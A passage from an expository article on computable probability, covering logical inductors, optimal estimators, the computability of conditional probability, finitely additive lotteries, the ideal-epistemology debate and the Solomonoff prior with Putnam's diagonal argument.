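| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4/27 | 12/27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/27 | 12/27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/27 | 15/27 |

B does better in every row, by a factor of 1.5 or 3. Its second guess is right whenever its first is, so it has only one chance to be wrong where A has two. The same happens at every later power of ten. Even if B is 100 bits longer than A and starts with 2^100 times less weight, it will overtake A after at most 171 powers of ten. The predictor ends up following programs like B, which output 1 at these positions with probability 4/9 or 5/9, depending on the earlier bit of f.

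The earlier guess came from ignorance about f(7) and contains no information about f(1000), so it shouldn't affect the later prediction. Scoring a program on the joint probability of all its answers rewards it for making its guesses consistent, even when this makes the later guesses worse.

### Proofs in a misleading order

Another approach is to start with a computable prior that obeys only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and to update it on each statement as somebody proves it. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a serious problem with this method, which is that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can push the reasoner's probability for an undecided statement s up or down as far and as often as they like while asserting only true statements.

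To raise the probability of s, they find a refutable statement B that the reasoner gives a probability above 1/3 assuming s is false. Such a B must exist, because otherwise the prior could be used to distinguish every program that returns "yes" from every program that returns "no". They then prove "B implies s", which is true because B is false. Updating on this removes more than a third of the probability of not-s and none of the probability of s, so the odds of s rise by a factor of more than 1.5. Ten such proofs raise the probability of s from 50% to above 98%. Proofs of "B implies not-s", with suitable choices of B, lower it again.

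The post offers a different prior, whose limiting beliefs depend only on which statements the reasoner eventually hears and not on their order.

### Prices and traders

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces Bayesian updating with a market. On each day n, a program publishes a price P_n(s) between 0 and 1 for every statement s, and only finitely many of these prices are nonzero. A share of s is worth $1 if s is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. A slow deductive process adds to a list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

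A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, adds that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit would produce a market that learns less but runs faster.

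Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader exploits the market, because it has never risked more than t/2 dollars and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

The general definition also covers statements that nobody ever proves. On day n, a world is plausible if it assigns true or false to every statement, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything proven so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across all days and all worlds plausible on those days has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of s at 20 cents and 10 shares of t at 30 cents, and the deductive process then proves "s or t". The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither s nor t is ever proven.

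The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Prices that meet this criterion form a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than the Dutch book condition because it protects the reasoner only against strategies that someone could find with limited computing time, and only against unlimited losses.

### Finding prices that traders can't exploit

Prices must be set to allow for strategies that depend on them. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell otherwise, it would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that a small change in prices causes only a small change in trades. If a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, at some price in between it does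 neither.

With many statements, the market needs a set of prices at which the trader cannot profit. To see that one exists, take any set of prices and add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. This adjustment is continuous and always produces another set of prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, and neither trade can make money in any world.

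A fixed point may involve irrational prices, but a program must publish fractions. For example, if the trader buys 1/2 − p^2 shares of a single statement at price p, the fixed point is √(1/2), about 0.7071. If the program publishes 0.7 instead, the trader buys 0.01 shares and makes at most 0.01 × $0.30 = $0.003.

The market only needs to approximate the fixed point. On day n, it searches through finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader's trade earns at most 2^(-n) dollars in any world. In the example, 0.7 passes on day 8, when the tolerance is about $0.0039, but fails on day 9, when it is about $0.0020. The search always ends because continuity guarantees that fractional prices close enough to the fixed point pass.

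Each check is also finite, because the strategy contains only finitely many statements and so only finitely many combinations of true and false are possible. Strategies use only operations such as addition, multiplication and taking a maximum, which a program can carry out exactly on fractions. The tolerances over all days add up to no more than $1, so the trader's total profit is at most $1.

The remaining step is to defeat infinitely many traders at once. No program can tell whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program when its polynomial time limit runs out. This list includes every efficient trader. For each whole number b, they make a copy of the kth trader that can never lose more than b dollars, and multiply its trades by 2^(-k-b). The kth trader starts trading on day k, so each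 day's calculation is finite.

Adding all these trades together gives a single supertrader. The copies can't lose more than $2 in total, since the sum of b × 2^(-k-b) over all k and b is 2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would too, and that copy's unlimited profits would outweigh the other copies' losses, so the supertrader would also exploit the market. But the market sets its prices so that the supertrader's profit never exceeds $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

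### What a logical inductor gets right

Many properties follow from this one criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

The price of every statement converges. If the price of s kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices, written P_∞, are coherent, so the price of every provable statement converges to 1 and the price of every refutable one to 0. Demski's prior already had a coherent limit, so the more valuable results concern the prices before the statements are proved or refuted.

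Suppose an efficient program writes down a sequence of programs m_1, m_2, …, all of which halt. The price of "m_n halts" on day n then converges to 1 as n grows, even if m_n takes far longer than n days to halt. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying shares and wait for them to pay out. Assigning probability 0 until a program halts violates this condition whenever the programs run for long enough. Assigning probability 1 to everything would satisfy it, but would violate the corresponding condition for programs that provably never halt, for which the price of "m_n halts" on day n must converge to 0.

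When a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove it, the limiting price of "it halts" stays strictly above 0. If the price approached 0, a trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, but in some plausible world all of its shares would be worth $1 each. A logical inductor avoids Sawin and Demski's conclusion because its prices for true statements of the form "p never halts" don't all approach 1.

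This remaining doubt has little effect on predictions about any computable length of time. For any computable function f and any program that never halts, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "it halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. For example, if Antihydra, the six-state machine from the previous section, runs forever but nobody can ever prove it, a logical inductor will always leave some probability that it halts. But the probability it assigns on day n to Antihydra halting within 2^n steps, or any faster-growing computable number of steps, will still converge to 0. The same is true of a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the probability on day n of "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" converges to 1, while the probability of "there is no contradiction" converges to something less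 than 1.

Logical inductors can also learn frequencies. If the statements in a sequence are true a third of the time, and no efficient method that uses the market's prices can pick out a subset with a different frequency, the price of the nth statement on day n converges to 1/3. The length-weighted predictor failed to do this. This randomness condition is stronger than the one in Garrabrant's example, because the prices may take longer than 2^n steps to compute, and the truth values must look random even to someone who can see those prices.

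The market can also price statements about programs that depend on its own prices. Suppose the nth statement in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. As n grows, that price converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 cents it will be on.

A logical inductor can predict both mathematical facts and observations. Suppose the language contains symbols b_1, b_2, … that the axioms never mention, each standing for an unknown bit. The limiting prices P_∞ then assign a probability to every finite string of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities dominate the universal semimeasure M, also known as the Solomonoff prior, meaning that for some positive constant C, P_∞ gives every string at least C times the probability that M does.

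M does not dominate P_∞ in turn. P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, coded as infinite strings of bits. M is lower semicomputable (it can be approximated from below), so if it also gave this set positive probability, a random process could generate such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. This argument does not apply to P_∞ because it is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

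### Computable prices with an uncomputable limit

A program can compute each day's prices exactly, as a finite list of fractions, but no program can compute their limits, P_∞. This is because P_∞ is coherent, and the argument about programs that return "yes" or "no" showed that no program can approximate a coherent assignment over these axioms even to within 1/4.

The prices therefore have no computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could take any statement and compute a day after which the statement's price stays within 1/4 of its limit. Running the market until that day would then approximate the limit to within 1/4, which no program can do for every statement. If an agent sees a price of 0.3 for "p returns yes", no general method can determine whether that price is close to its limit or will later rise to 1.

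The criterion also guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so someone could set every price on day 23 to 0 and all the theorems would still hold. They describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and its convergence bounds are poor. It also doesn't choose which questions to work on, so an agent that needs one question answered can't direct the computation towards it.

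### Judging an approximation by its average error

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different standard in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) and later developed it with Alexander Appel. She treats the answer to a hard problem as a random variable from the point of view of a reasoner with limited computing time. Questions come from a known probability distribution, and an estimator must answer each one in polynomial time. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a smaller average squared error, apart from a difference that shrinks as the size parameter of the questions grows.

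Average squared error is lowest when the estimate is the right probability. If the answer is 1 a third of the time and no efficient method can predict when, an estimate of 1/3 has an average squared error of 2/9. An estimate of 4/9 adds (4/9 − 1/3)^2, or about 0.012. Each question has its own estimate and score, so agreeing with an earlier guess does not in itself improve the score.

Optimal estimators behave in some ways like ordinary expected values. Let P be the estimate, f the true answer and Q any quantity that a program can compute efficiently from the question. If the error P − f were correlated with Q, subtracting a suitable multiple of Q from P would reduce the average squared error. For an optimal estimator, that reduction must be negligible, so its error is almost uncorrelated with every such Q. The sum of optimal estimates for two quantities is therefore an optimal estimate for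 their sum, because if two errors are each almost uncorrelated with Q, so is their sum.

The guarantee depends heavily on how the questions are chosen. Suppose the questions are about bits of Garrabrant's sequence E, drawn evenly from the first million positions. Only six of those positions are powers of ten, so an estimator could be completely wrong about all six and add at most 0.000006 to its average error. A logical inductor's prices at powers of ten must eventually become accurate, because traders can trade only on those positions. For an estimator's guarantee to ensure accuracy there, the distribution of questions would have to give those positions substantial weight.

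An agent can sometimes measure how good its estimates are. Suppose it estimates the probability that the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3. It can create test questions by multiplying primes that it already knows, so it can check its estimates without factoring anything. If each squared error is between 0 and 1, 10,000 independent test questions will give the average squared error to within 0.02 with a probability of more than 99.9%. The test covers only questions from the same distribution, and it cannot show that no better estimator exists. The agent also can't use it for most statements of the form "p never halts", because it has no general way to generate random examples with their correct answers.

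## Updating on evidence with computable probabilities

No program can compute a coherent probability for every statement about programs, but many agents only need probabilities for things like coin tosses and measurements. A program can often compute these with an error bound. Bayesian epistemology, which studies rational belief using probability, has two main requirements for such an agent. Its beliefs must obey the probability laws, and when it learns that A is true, its new probability for B must equal its old probability for B given A. An agent with a fully computable prior can meet these requirements in many cases, but not all.

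### Events with positive probability

Suppose the possible outcomes are infinite sequences of bits. A probability measure is computable if a single program, given any finite string w and any n, returns a fraction within 2^(-n) of the probability that the sequence begins with w. Similar definitions cover real numbers and other outcomes. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) explain in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that a distribution is computable exactly when a program with access to random bits can sample from it. Computable distributions include the normal, the uniform and other standard distributions.

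A computable measure still gives some events uncomputable probabilities. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. Let e be the number of tosses, and let A be the event that program e halts. The first head comes on toss e with probability 2^(-e), so P(A) is the number c from the first section, which a program can approximate only from below.

The event that the first head comes on an even-numbered toss is easier. Watching the tosses eventually shows whether it happened, unless every toss is tails, which has probability 0. Ackerman and colleagues call such events almost decidable, and their probabilities are computable. Here the probability is 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3.

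If A and B are almost decidable and P(A) is positive, a program can compute the probability of B given A, which is P(A and B)/P(A). It first approximates P(A) more and more closely until an approximation exceeds its error bound. Subtracting the error bound from that approximation gives a positive lower bound d on P(A). The program then approximates P(A) and P(A and B) to within d × 2^(-n-1), replacing any approximation to P(A) below d with d. The two errors each change the ratio by at most 2^(-n-1), so the computed ratio is within 2^(-n) of the true value.

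Less probable evidence requires more precise approximations. If d is 2^(-20), an answer within 2^(-10) requires approximations within 2^(-31). If P(A) is 0, the search for d never ends.

### Conditioning on an exact value

An exact temperature or length usually has probability 0, so the ratio that defines conditional probability becomes 0/0. Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 definition avoids this by treating the conditional probability of B as a function of the measured value x. Integrating this function over any range of values, weighted by their probability, must give the probability that B is true and the value is in that range. This leaves the function undetermined on any set of values with total probability 0. If the function can be chosen to be continuous, however, its value at x is fixed as the limit of the ordinary ratios for narrower and narrower intervals around x.

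Without continuity, finitely many digits of x can be useless. Suppose a coin toss decides whether X is a random fraction from a list or a random point on the interval from 0 to 1. A point from the interval is irrational with probability 1, so given the exact value of X, the probability that it came from the list is 1 if X is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational. But no finite number of digits is enough to tell which it is. Ackerman and colleagues show that a program can still make the average error arbitrarily small by answering 1 only when X is extremely close to one of the first k fractions on the list.

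Their main theorem is that a computable joint distribution can have a conditional distribution that no program can compute, even when that conditional distribution is continuous except on a set of probability 0. They prove it by hiding halting times in the digits of a number X, which a program generates as follows:

1. Choose program n with probability (4/5) × 5^(-n), where n is 0, 1, 2 and so on.
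2. Run the chosen program, writing one fair random bit of X for each step at which it doesn't halt.
3. If it halts at step k, write a biased kth bit, which is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3.
4. Continue with fair random bits forever.

We can find the first k bits of X by running the chosen program for k steps, so the joint distribution of X and the program's number is computable. Suppose someone sees X but not which program produced it, and wants to know the probability that it was program 0, which we can take to be a simple infinite loop.

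A program that never halts makes all values of X equally likely. Compared with that, a program that halts at step k makes a particular value x 4/3 times as likely if the kth bit of x is 0, and 2/3 times as likely if it is 1. Multiplying by 3 gives each program n a weight a_n, which is 3 if it never halts and 4 or 2 if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of program 0 given X = x is 3/τ, where

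τ = 3 + a_1/5 + a_2/25 + a_3/125 + …

The weights are digits of τ in base 5. Since they are all 2, 3 or 4, the later digits can't hide the value of a_1:

| Program 1 | a_1 | Probability of program 0 given X = x |
|---|---|---|
| Halts at a step where x has a 0 | 4 | 0.750 to 0.769 |
| Never halts | 3 | 0.789 to 0.811 |
| Halts at a step where x has a 1 | 2 | 0.833 to 0.857 |

For x = 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, anyone who could approximate this conditional probability within 0.005 would know whether program 1 halts. They could then subtract a_1/5 and use a better approximation to find a_2, and so on for every program. Approximations with known error bounds would therefore solve the halting problem. The problem extends beyond 1/3, since Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute these conditional probabilities on any set of values of X with total probability above 5/6.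 A smoother version of the construction gives a conditional distribution that is continuous everywhere but still uncomputable.

The difficulty comes from conditioning on all the bits of X at once. The first k bits have positive probability, so an agent that has read only those can update on them and bound the error. But it can't compute how far its current probability is from its probability given all of X. Suppose program 1 halts at step one billion and the other programs have no effect. The probability of program 0 stays at 0.80 for 999,999,999 bits and then moves to about 0.76 or 0.85.

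The agent's successive probabilities do converge, so the exact conditional probability is limit computable. *On computability and disintegration* (2015) shows that this is typical by proving that, for distributions with a suitable continuous conditional distribution, conditioning is exactly as hard as taking the limit of a convergent sequence.

A general-purpose conditioning program faces a further problem, because it must work from finite approximations to the joint distribution. Changing a distribution to add a one-in-a-billion chance that X is exactly 1/3 and Y is exactly 0 changes no event's probability by more than a billionth. But if X = 1/3 previously had probability 0, Y is now certain to be 0 given X = 1/3. Suppose a conditioning program never makes a false claim. Ackerman and colleagues use this kind of change to show that, for any computable distribution and value of X, there is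 a description of the distribution from which the program never deduces anything informative about Y.

### Why measurement error helps

Scientists condition on measurements all the time, and real instruments make errors. Ackerman and colleagues prove that random error can make conditioning computable again. Suppose an instrument reports X = U + E, where U is the true quantity and E is an error independent of U and of everything else the agent wants to learn about. If the distribution of E has a bounded, computable density, the conditional distribution given X is computable. A computable error distribution that is smooth enough always has a computable density.

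Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 20 or 21 degrees, and a thermometer's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A reading of 20.2 is about 3.3 (e^1.2) times as likely at 20 degrees as at 21, so the probability of 20 degrees is about 77%. Changing the reading to 20.2001 changes that probability by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the agent needs only the first few digits of the reading.

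The same thing happens if we add noise to the number X that encodes halting times. A program that halts at step 100 affects only the hundredth bit of X. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 blurs that bit almost completely, so an agent can ignore programs that halt late and know how much error this introduces. As the noise shrinks, the conditional distribution approaches the exact one. But no program can compute how little noise is enough for a given accuracy, because it could then also compute the exact conditional distribution, which is uncomputable.

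A digital display that rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree avoids the problem in another way, because each possible reading has positive probability. The impossibility theorem therefore limits software meant to condition any model on any exact value more than it limits an agent using an instrument with a well-understood error.

Updating correctly also doesn't guarantee that an agent approaches the truth. *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) studies when an agent with computable probabilities does. Under a condition on how the data relate to the unknown parameter, they prove a computable form of convergence to the truth for parameters that are Schnorr random, meaning they pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind.

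### A fair lottery over the whole numbers

The probability laws require finite additivity, which means that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B can't both happen. Standard probability theory also requires countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive events. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti objected that countable additivity rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for each whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to be equal and add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if each is positive and 0 if each is 0. With only finite additivity, each ticket can have probability 0 while some ticket is certain to win.

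Lopez-Wild argued in 2024 that computability settles this dispute. He proved that if the events are built up from a countable collection, every computable, finitely additive probability is also countably additive.

The lottery shows why. Suppose a program can compute the probability that the winning number is in any given set, which it receives as an endless list of answers to "is 1 in the set?", "is 2 in the set?" and so on. For the set of all whole numbers, the correct probability is 1, so the program must eventually return a fraction above 3/4. By then it has read answers only up to some number m. For the set of numbers from 1 to m, it reads the same answers and returns the same fraction, even though the correct probability is 0.

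The general proof uses the fact that every computable function is continuous, because a program must produce each approximation from a finite part of its input. If P is finitely but not countably additive, there are growing sets A_1, A_2, … whose probabilities don't approach the probability of their union. A program approximating the union's probability uses only finitely many answers about the union, and those answers are also true of A_n for all large enough n. The program therefore gives the same approximation for the union and for these A_n, so it can't compute both probabilities to arbitrary accuracy.

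This argument depends on how the program receives a set. Some sets follow a repeating pattern apart from finitely many exceptions, such as the even numbers, or the multiples of 3 except 3 and 6. Each of these sets has a finite description, from which a program can compute the set's probability as the fraction of numbers in the repeating pattern, which is 1/2 for the even numbers and 1/3 for the multiples of 3 except 3 and 6. These probabilities are finitely additive and give every single number probability 0, so they form a computable fair lottery, though only over these sets.

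Lopez-Wild's conclusion that bounded agents can't have merely finitely additive beliefs therefore needs an additional assumption about how agents represent events. His argument does succeed against a lottery that assigns a probability to every set of whole numbers, since most of those sets have no finite description. The existence of such a lottery depends on the axiom of choice, and the proof gives no way to calculate its probabilities.

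### From comparisons to numbers

An agent might start with only comparisons, such as "rain is more likely than snow", instead of the numerical probabilities assumed so far. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* shows how to compute numerical probabilities from such comparisons. The comparisons must rank all events consistently and satisfy a continuity condition that ensures countable additivity. Every event with positive probability must also contain a less likely event with positive probability.

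His computability condition is that a program can confirm every true statement of the form "A is less likely than B", where A and B come from a countable collection of simple events. The program doesn't have to recognise when A and B are equally likely, which isn't always possible even with computable probabilities.

Under these conditions, exactly one probability measure agrees with the comparisons, and a program can compute it. The program repeatedly divides the space of outcomes into equally likely halves. To find each half, it builds two sets that stay nearly equally likely and divides more and more of the remainder between them. After four rounds, there are 16 equally likely pieces. If an event is more likely than five pieces together but less likely than seven, its probability is between 5/16 and 7/16, and further rounds narrow the range. Because these ranges overlap, the program never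 has to detect an exact tie.

The theorem gives a clear meaning to the claim that an agent has computable beliefs, even if the agent never thinks in numbers. But the requirement that events can always be divided further is strong. An agent with beliefs only about tomorrow's weather doesn't meet this requirement, though it would if it also had beliefs about an endless sequence of coin tosses.

### Should an agent follow a rule it can't compute?

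Philosophers disagree about whether facts like these should change what counts as rational. Jennifer Carr defends ideal epistemology, which *Why Ideal Epistemology?* describes as the study of what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Non-ideal epistemology studies norms that most humans can satisfy most of the time. According to Lopez-Wild, Carr objects that the non-ideal approach has no principled way to decide which limitations are excuses. Its supporters usually excuse people for limited memory but not for implicit biases, and she thinks only convention separates the two.

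David Thorstad replies that the line can follow an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the capacities that stay fixed over time. This architecture includes the capacity of a person's working memory but not its current contents. What is rational for an agent then depends on its abilities and the resources needed to use them, so two agents with the same evidence can face different standards.

Lopez-Wild proposes computability as a middle position that sets one standard for every real agent, whatever its particular abilities. If no computable agent can follow a rule, then real agents have no obligation to follow it, though this doesn't mean that they ought to break it. Gordon Belot's *That Does Not Compute* (2023) applies a similar test to theories of chance. Many philosophers think that rational beliefs should match known chances, and Belot counts it against a theory of chance if no computable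 agent could satisfy this norm.

The inference from "no computable agent can" to "no agent ought" relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Carr rejects for ideal norms. This is reasonable if an ideal is a standard for evaluating beliefs rather than an instruction. In the halting-time example, if the exact conditional probability is 0.80, a belief of 0.79 is more accurate than one of 0.50, whether or not anyone can compute the exact value. But without an error bound, an agent can't use this standard to check its own beliefs. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) questions a different part of Carr's defence, arguing that anyone who wants robust norms must also check whether the results of ideal epistemology hold in less idealised settings.

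No program can condition every computable distribution on every exact value, but an agent can still condition on events with positive probability and on suitably noisy measurements. So even if "ought" implies "can", the impossible cases don't excuse an agent from updating in the possible ones. It would be strange to excuse it from updating on a thermometer reading because it can't condition a distribution that encodes halting times.

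Approximation also weakens the inference. A reasonable replacement for an uncomputable norm is often to get as close to it as required, but whether an agent can do this varies:

- **Positive-probability events and suitable noisy measurements:** a program can compute the conditional probability to any required accuracy, so the approximate norm is achievable.
- **Exact values in the halting-time example:** a program can converge to the right probability, but no program can guarantee whatever accuracy is required. One with the correct halting answers for the first few hidden programs built in could guarantee 0.005, but greater accuracy would need more and more of these answers.
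- **De Finetti's lottery:** an agent could choose evenly from the first billion numbers. This gives almost exactly the right probability to even numbers, but gives probability 1 to "the winning number is at most a billion", which should have probability 0.

Computability is also too weak to be the only standard for real agents. A one-way function is easy to compute but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hard to reverse. Given the function's output on a random 1,000-bit string, a program could compute the conditional distribution of the string by checking all 2^1,000 possibilities, but no real agent could finish that computation. Lopez-Wild's standard can show that some demands are impossible to meet, but deciding which of the rest are reasonable requires the facts about time, memory and other resources that Thorstad wanted to include.

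## The Solomonoff prior and its computable substitutes

The agents in the previous section already had a prior, and an agent's prior limits what it can learn. An agent that treats a series of bits as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias will never predict 101010… better than chance. Adding that pattern to the prior helps with that series but not with other patterns the prior leaves out. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that includes every pattern a program can produce. No program can compute this prior, so anyone who wants to use it needs a computable substitute.

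### A prior over everything a program could print

The task is to predict a sequence one bit at a time, giving a probability for each next bit based on the bits so far. Solomonoff's prior, M, uses a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right and can't erase anything it has printed. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine of this kind prints something beginning with the string x when coin flips supply its program:

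M(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over every minimal program p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal here if no shorter beginning of it prints x, which prevents double counting. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with six can show how M behaves.

| Program | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 1, then nothing more |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1111… |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1000… |
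| 101 | 1/8 | 10, then nothing more |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0000… |
| 111 | 1/8 | Nothing |

The outputs of programs 00, 01, 100 and 101 begin with 1, so M(1) is 3/4. M(11) and M(10) are 1/4 each and add up to only 1/2, because program 00 prints a single 1 and then nothing. M is therefore a semimeasure, which gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and in which the continuations x0 and x1 may together have less probability than x. In a probability measure, the empty string has probability 1 and the probabilities of x0 and x1 always add up to that of x.

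M's main attraction is a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a program of k bits prints the sequence that the agent is observing. Because of that program, M(x) never falls below 2^(-k), however long x becomes. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that M assigned to each bit in turn. Each time M assigns the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, this product at least halves, so this can happen at most k times. For example, if a 100-bit program prints the sequence, M assigns the wrong bit a higher probability than the right one at most 100 times, even over a trillion bits.

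*Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) gives a similar bound for random data. If a program of k bits describes the true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most about 0.35k. For a 100-bit program, that is about 35. Both guarantees hold because M dominates every computable measure, meaning it gives each string at least a fixed positive fraction of that measure's probability.

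### Rising estimates and unstable ratios

A program can approximate M(x) from below in the same way as Ω, adding 2^(-|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. To predict the next bit, however, an agent needs a conditional probability. On the toy machine, the probability of another 1 after a first 1 is M(11)/M(1). Suppose the relevant programs print their bits at these times:

| Step | What happens | Estimate of M(1) | Estimate of M(11) | Ratio |
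|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 01 prints its first 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 00 prints its only 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 01 prints its second 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 100 prints its 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 900 | 101 prints its 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both estimates only rise, but their ratio goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls to 1/3. The ratio rises when a program prints a second 1 and falls when a program has printed only its first. At step 8, the agent knows that M(1) is at least 1/2 and M(11) is at least 1/4, but it doesn't know whether the conditional probability is at least 1/2 or which way the ratio will move next.

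### What to do with programs that stop printing

The missing probability in M is awkward for an agent that knows its sequence will continue. Researchers have proposed two repairs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how hard each resulting prior is to approximate. The last column gives the probability of a second 1 on the toy machine.

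| Version | Probability of a string | Conditional probability | Second 1 after a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable | 1/3 |
| M, normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable | 1/2 |
| M without finite-output programs | Not limit computable | Not limit computable | 2/3 |
| M without finite-output programs, normalised | Not limit computable | Not limit computable | 2/3 |

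Normalising M means scaling up the probabilities of x0 and x1 so that they add up to the probability of x, while keeping their ratio the same. On the toy machine, M gives 11 and 10 equal probability, so each bit has normalised probability 1/2 after a first 1. The normalised prior is limit computable because a program can calculate it from estimates of M, but it is not lower semicomputable. If it were, there would be rising lower bounds on the probabilities of all n-bit strings, and because these probabilities add up to 1, the lower bounds would also give an upper bound on each one. The prior would then be computable, which the next subsection shows is impossible.

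The other repair discards every program whose output is finite. On the toy machine, this removes 00, 101 and 111. Of the programs that print a first 1, only 01 and 100 remain, with probabilities 1/4 and 1/8, so a second 1 gets 2/3. This repair requires knowing which programs print forever. For each n, a program can approximate from below the total probability that M gives to all n-bit continuations of x. As n grows, that total falls towards the new prior's value for x. For x = 1, the totals are 3/4 for the string itself, 1/2 for its two-bit continuations, and 3/8 for longer ones. The new prior's value is therefore a limit of limits, and no single sequence of guesses is guaranteed to converge to it.

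Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, no program's guesses converge to the new prior. Their construction can use the first section's problem of whether a program prints infinitely many digits. For each n, they give the machine a special program of n+2 bits. It prints n+1 ones and a zero, then simulates program n and prints another zero whenever program n prints a digit. The rest of the machine treats every string the same as its complement, the string with 0s and 1s swapped. The string of n+1 ones and a zero is therefore more probable than its complement by 2^(-n-2) if program n prints infinitely many digits, and equally probable otherwise. If a program's guesses converged to both probabilities, comparing them would give guesses about whether program n prints infinitely many digits that eventually settle on the right answer, which no program's guesses can do for every n.

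A program with access to correct answers about halting could approximate this prior from above. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be of any use. The plain M and its normalised form meet that standard, but the versions without finite-output programs do not.

### No computable predictor learns every pattern

In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no computable method of prediction could learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction*.

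For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. A program can build this sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the probabilities of the two bits add up to 1.

If the predictor supplies only approximations with an error bound, the construction can use the weaker comparison from the first section, which always finishes. It approximates the probability of a 1 to within 0.01, chooses 1 if the approximation is at most 0.5, and chooses 0 otherwise. The predictor then gives the chosen bit a probability of at most 0.51, so it still never approaches certainty about that bit.

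For example, after t bits of which s were 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is 1. Suppose the construction breaks ties by choosing 1. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0. This returns the probability to 1/2, and the sequence continues 101010…. The rule never learns this pattern, which most people would notice within ten bits. A predictor that also checks for alternation would learn it, but the construction would produce a different sequence for that predictor.

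M learns every computable sequence, so neither M nor its predictions can be computable. Sterkenburg uses a variation on the same idea to show that its predictions aren't lower semicomputable either. Suppose a program could confirm every true statement that M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. A second program could use it to search for a number of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search would succeed because M learns the sequence 111…. The second program would then print that many 1s and a 0, and repeat the process, each time searching for how many 1s to add to what it has already printed. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence.

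Putnam's argument also explains why M includes programs that stop printing. A mixture of all computable probability measures would learn every computable sequence without any missing probability, but that argument shows the mixture isn't computable. It can't be lower semicomputable either, because any probability measure that a program can approximate from below is computable. A program can, however, list every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and M is one of them. Sterkenburg is not persuaded that this escapes the problem, because M's probabilities for whole strings are lower semicomputable but its predictions are only limit computable. Putnam's construction works again among limit computable predictors, given access to correct answers about halting.

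### Different machines, different approximations

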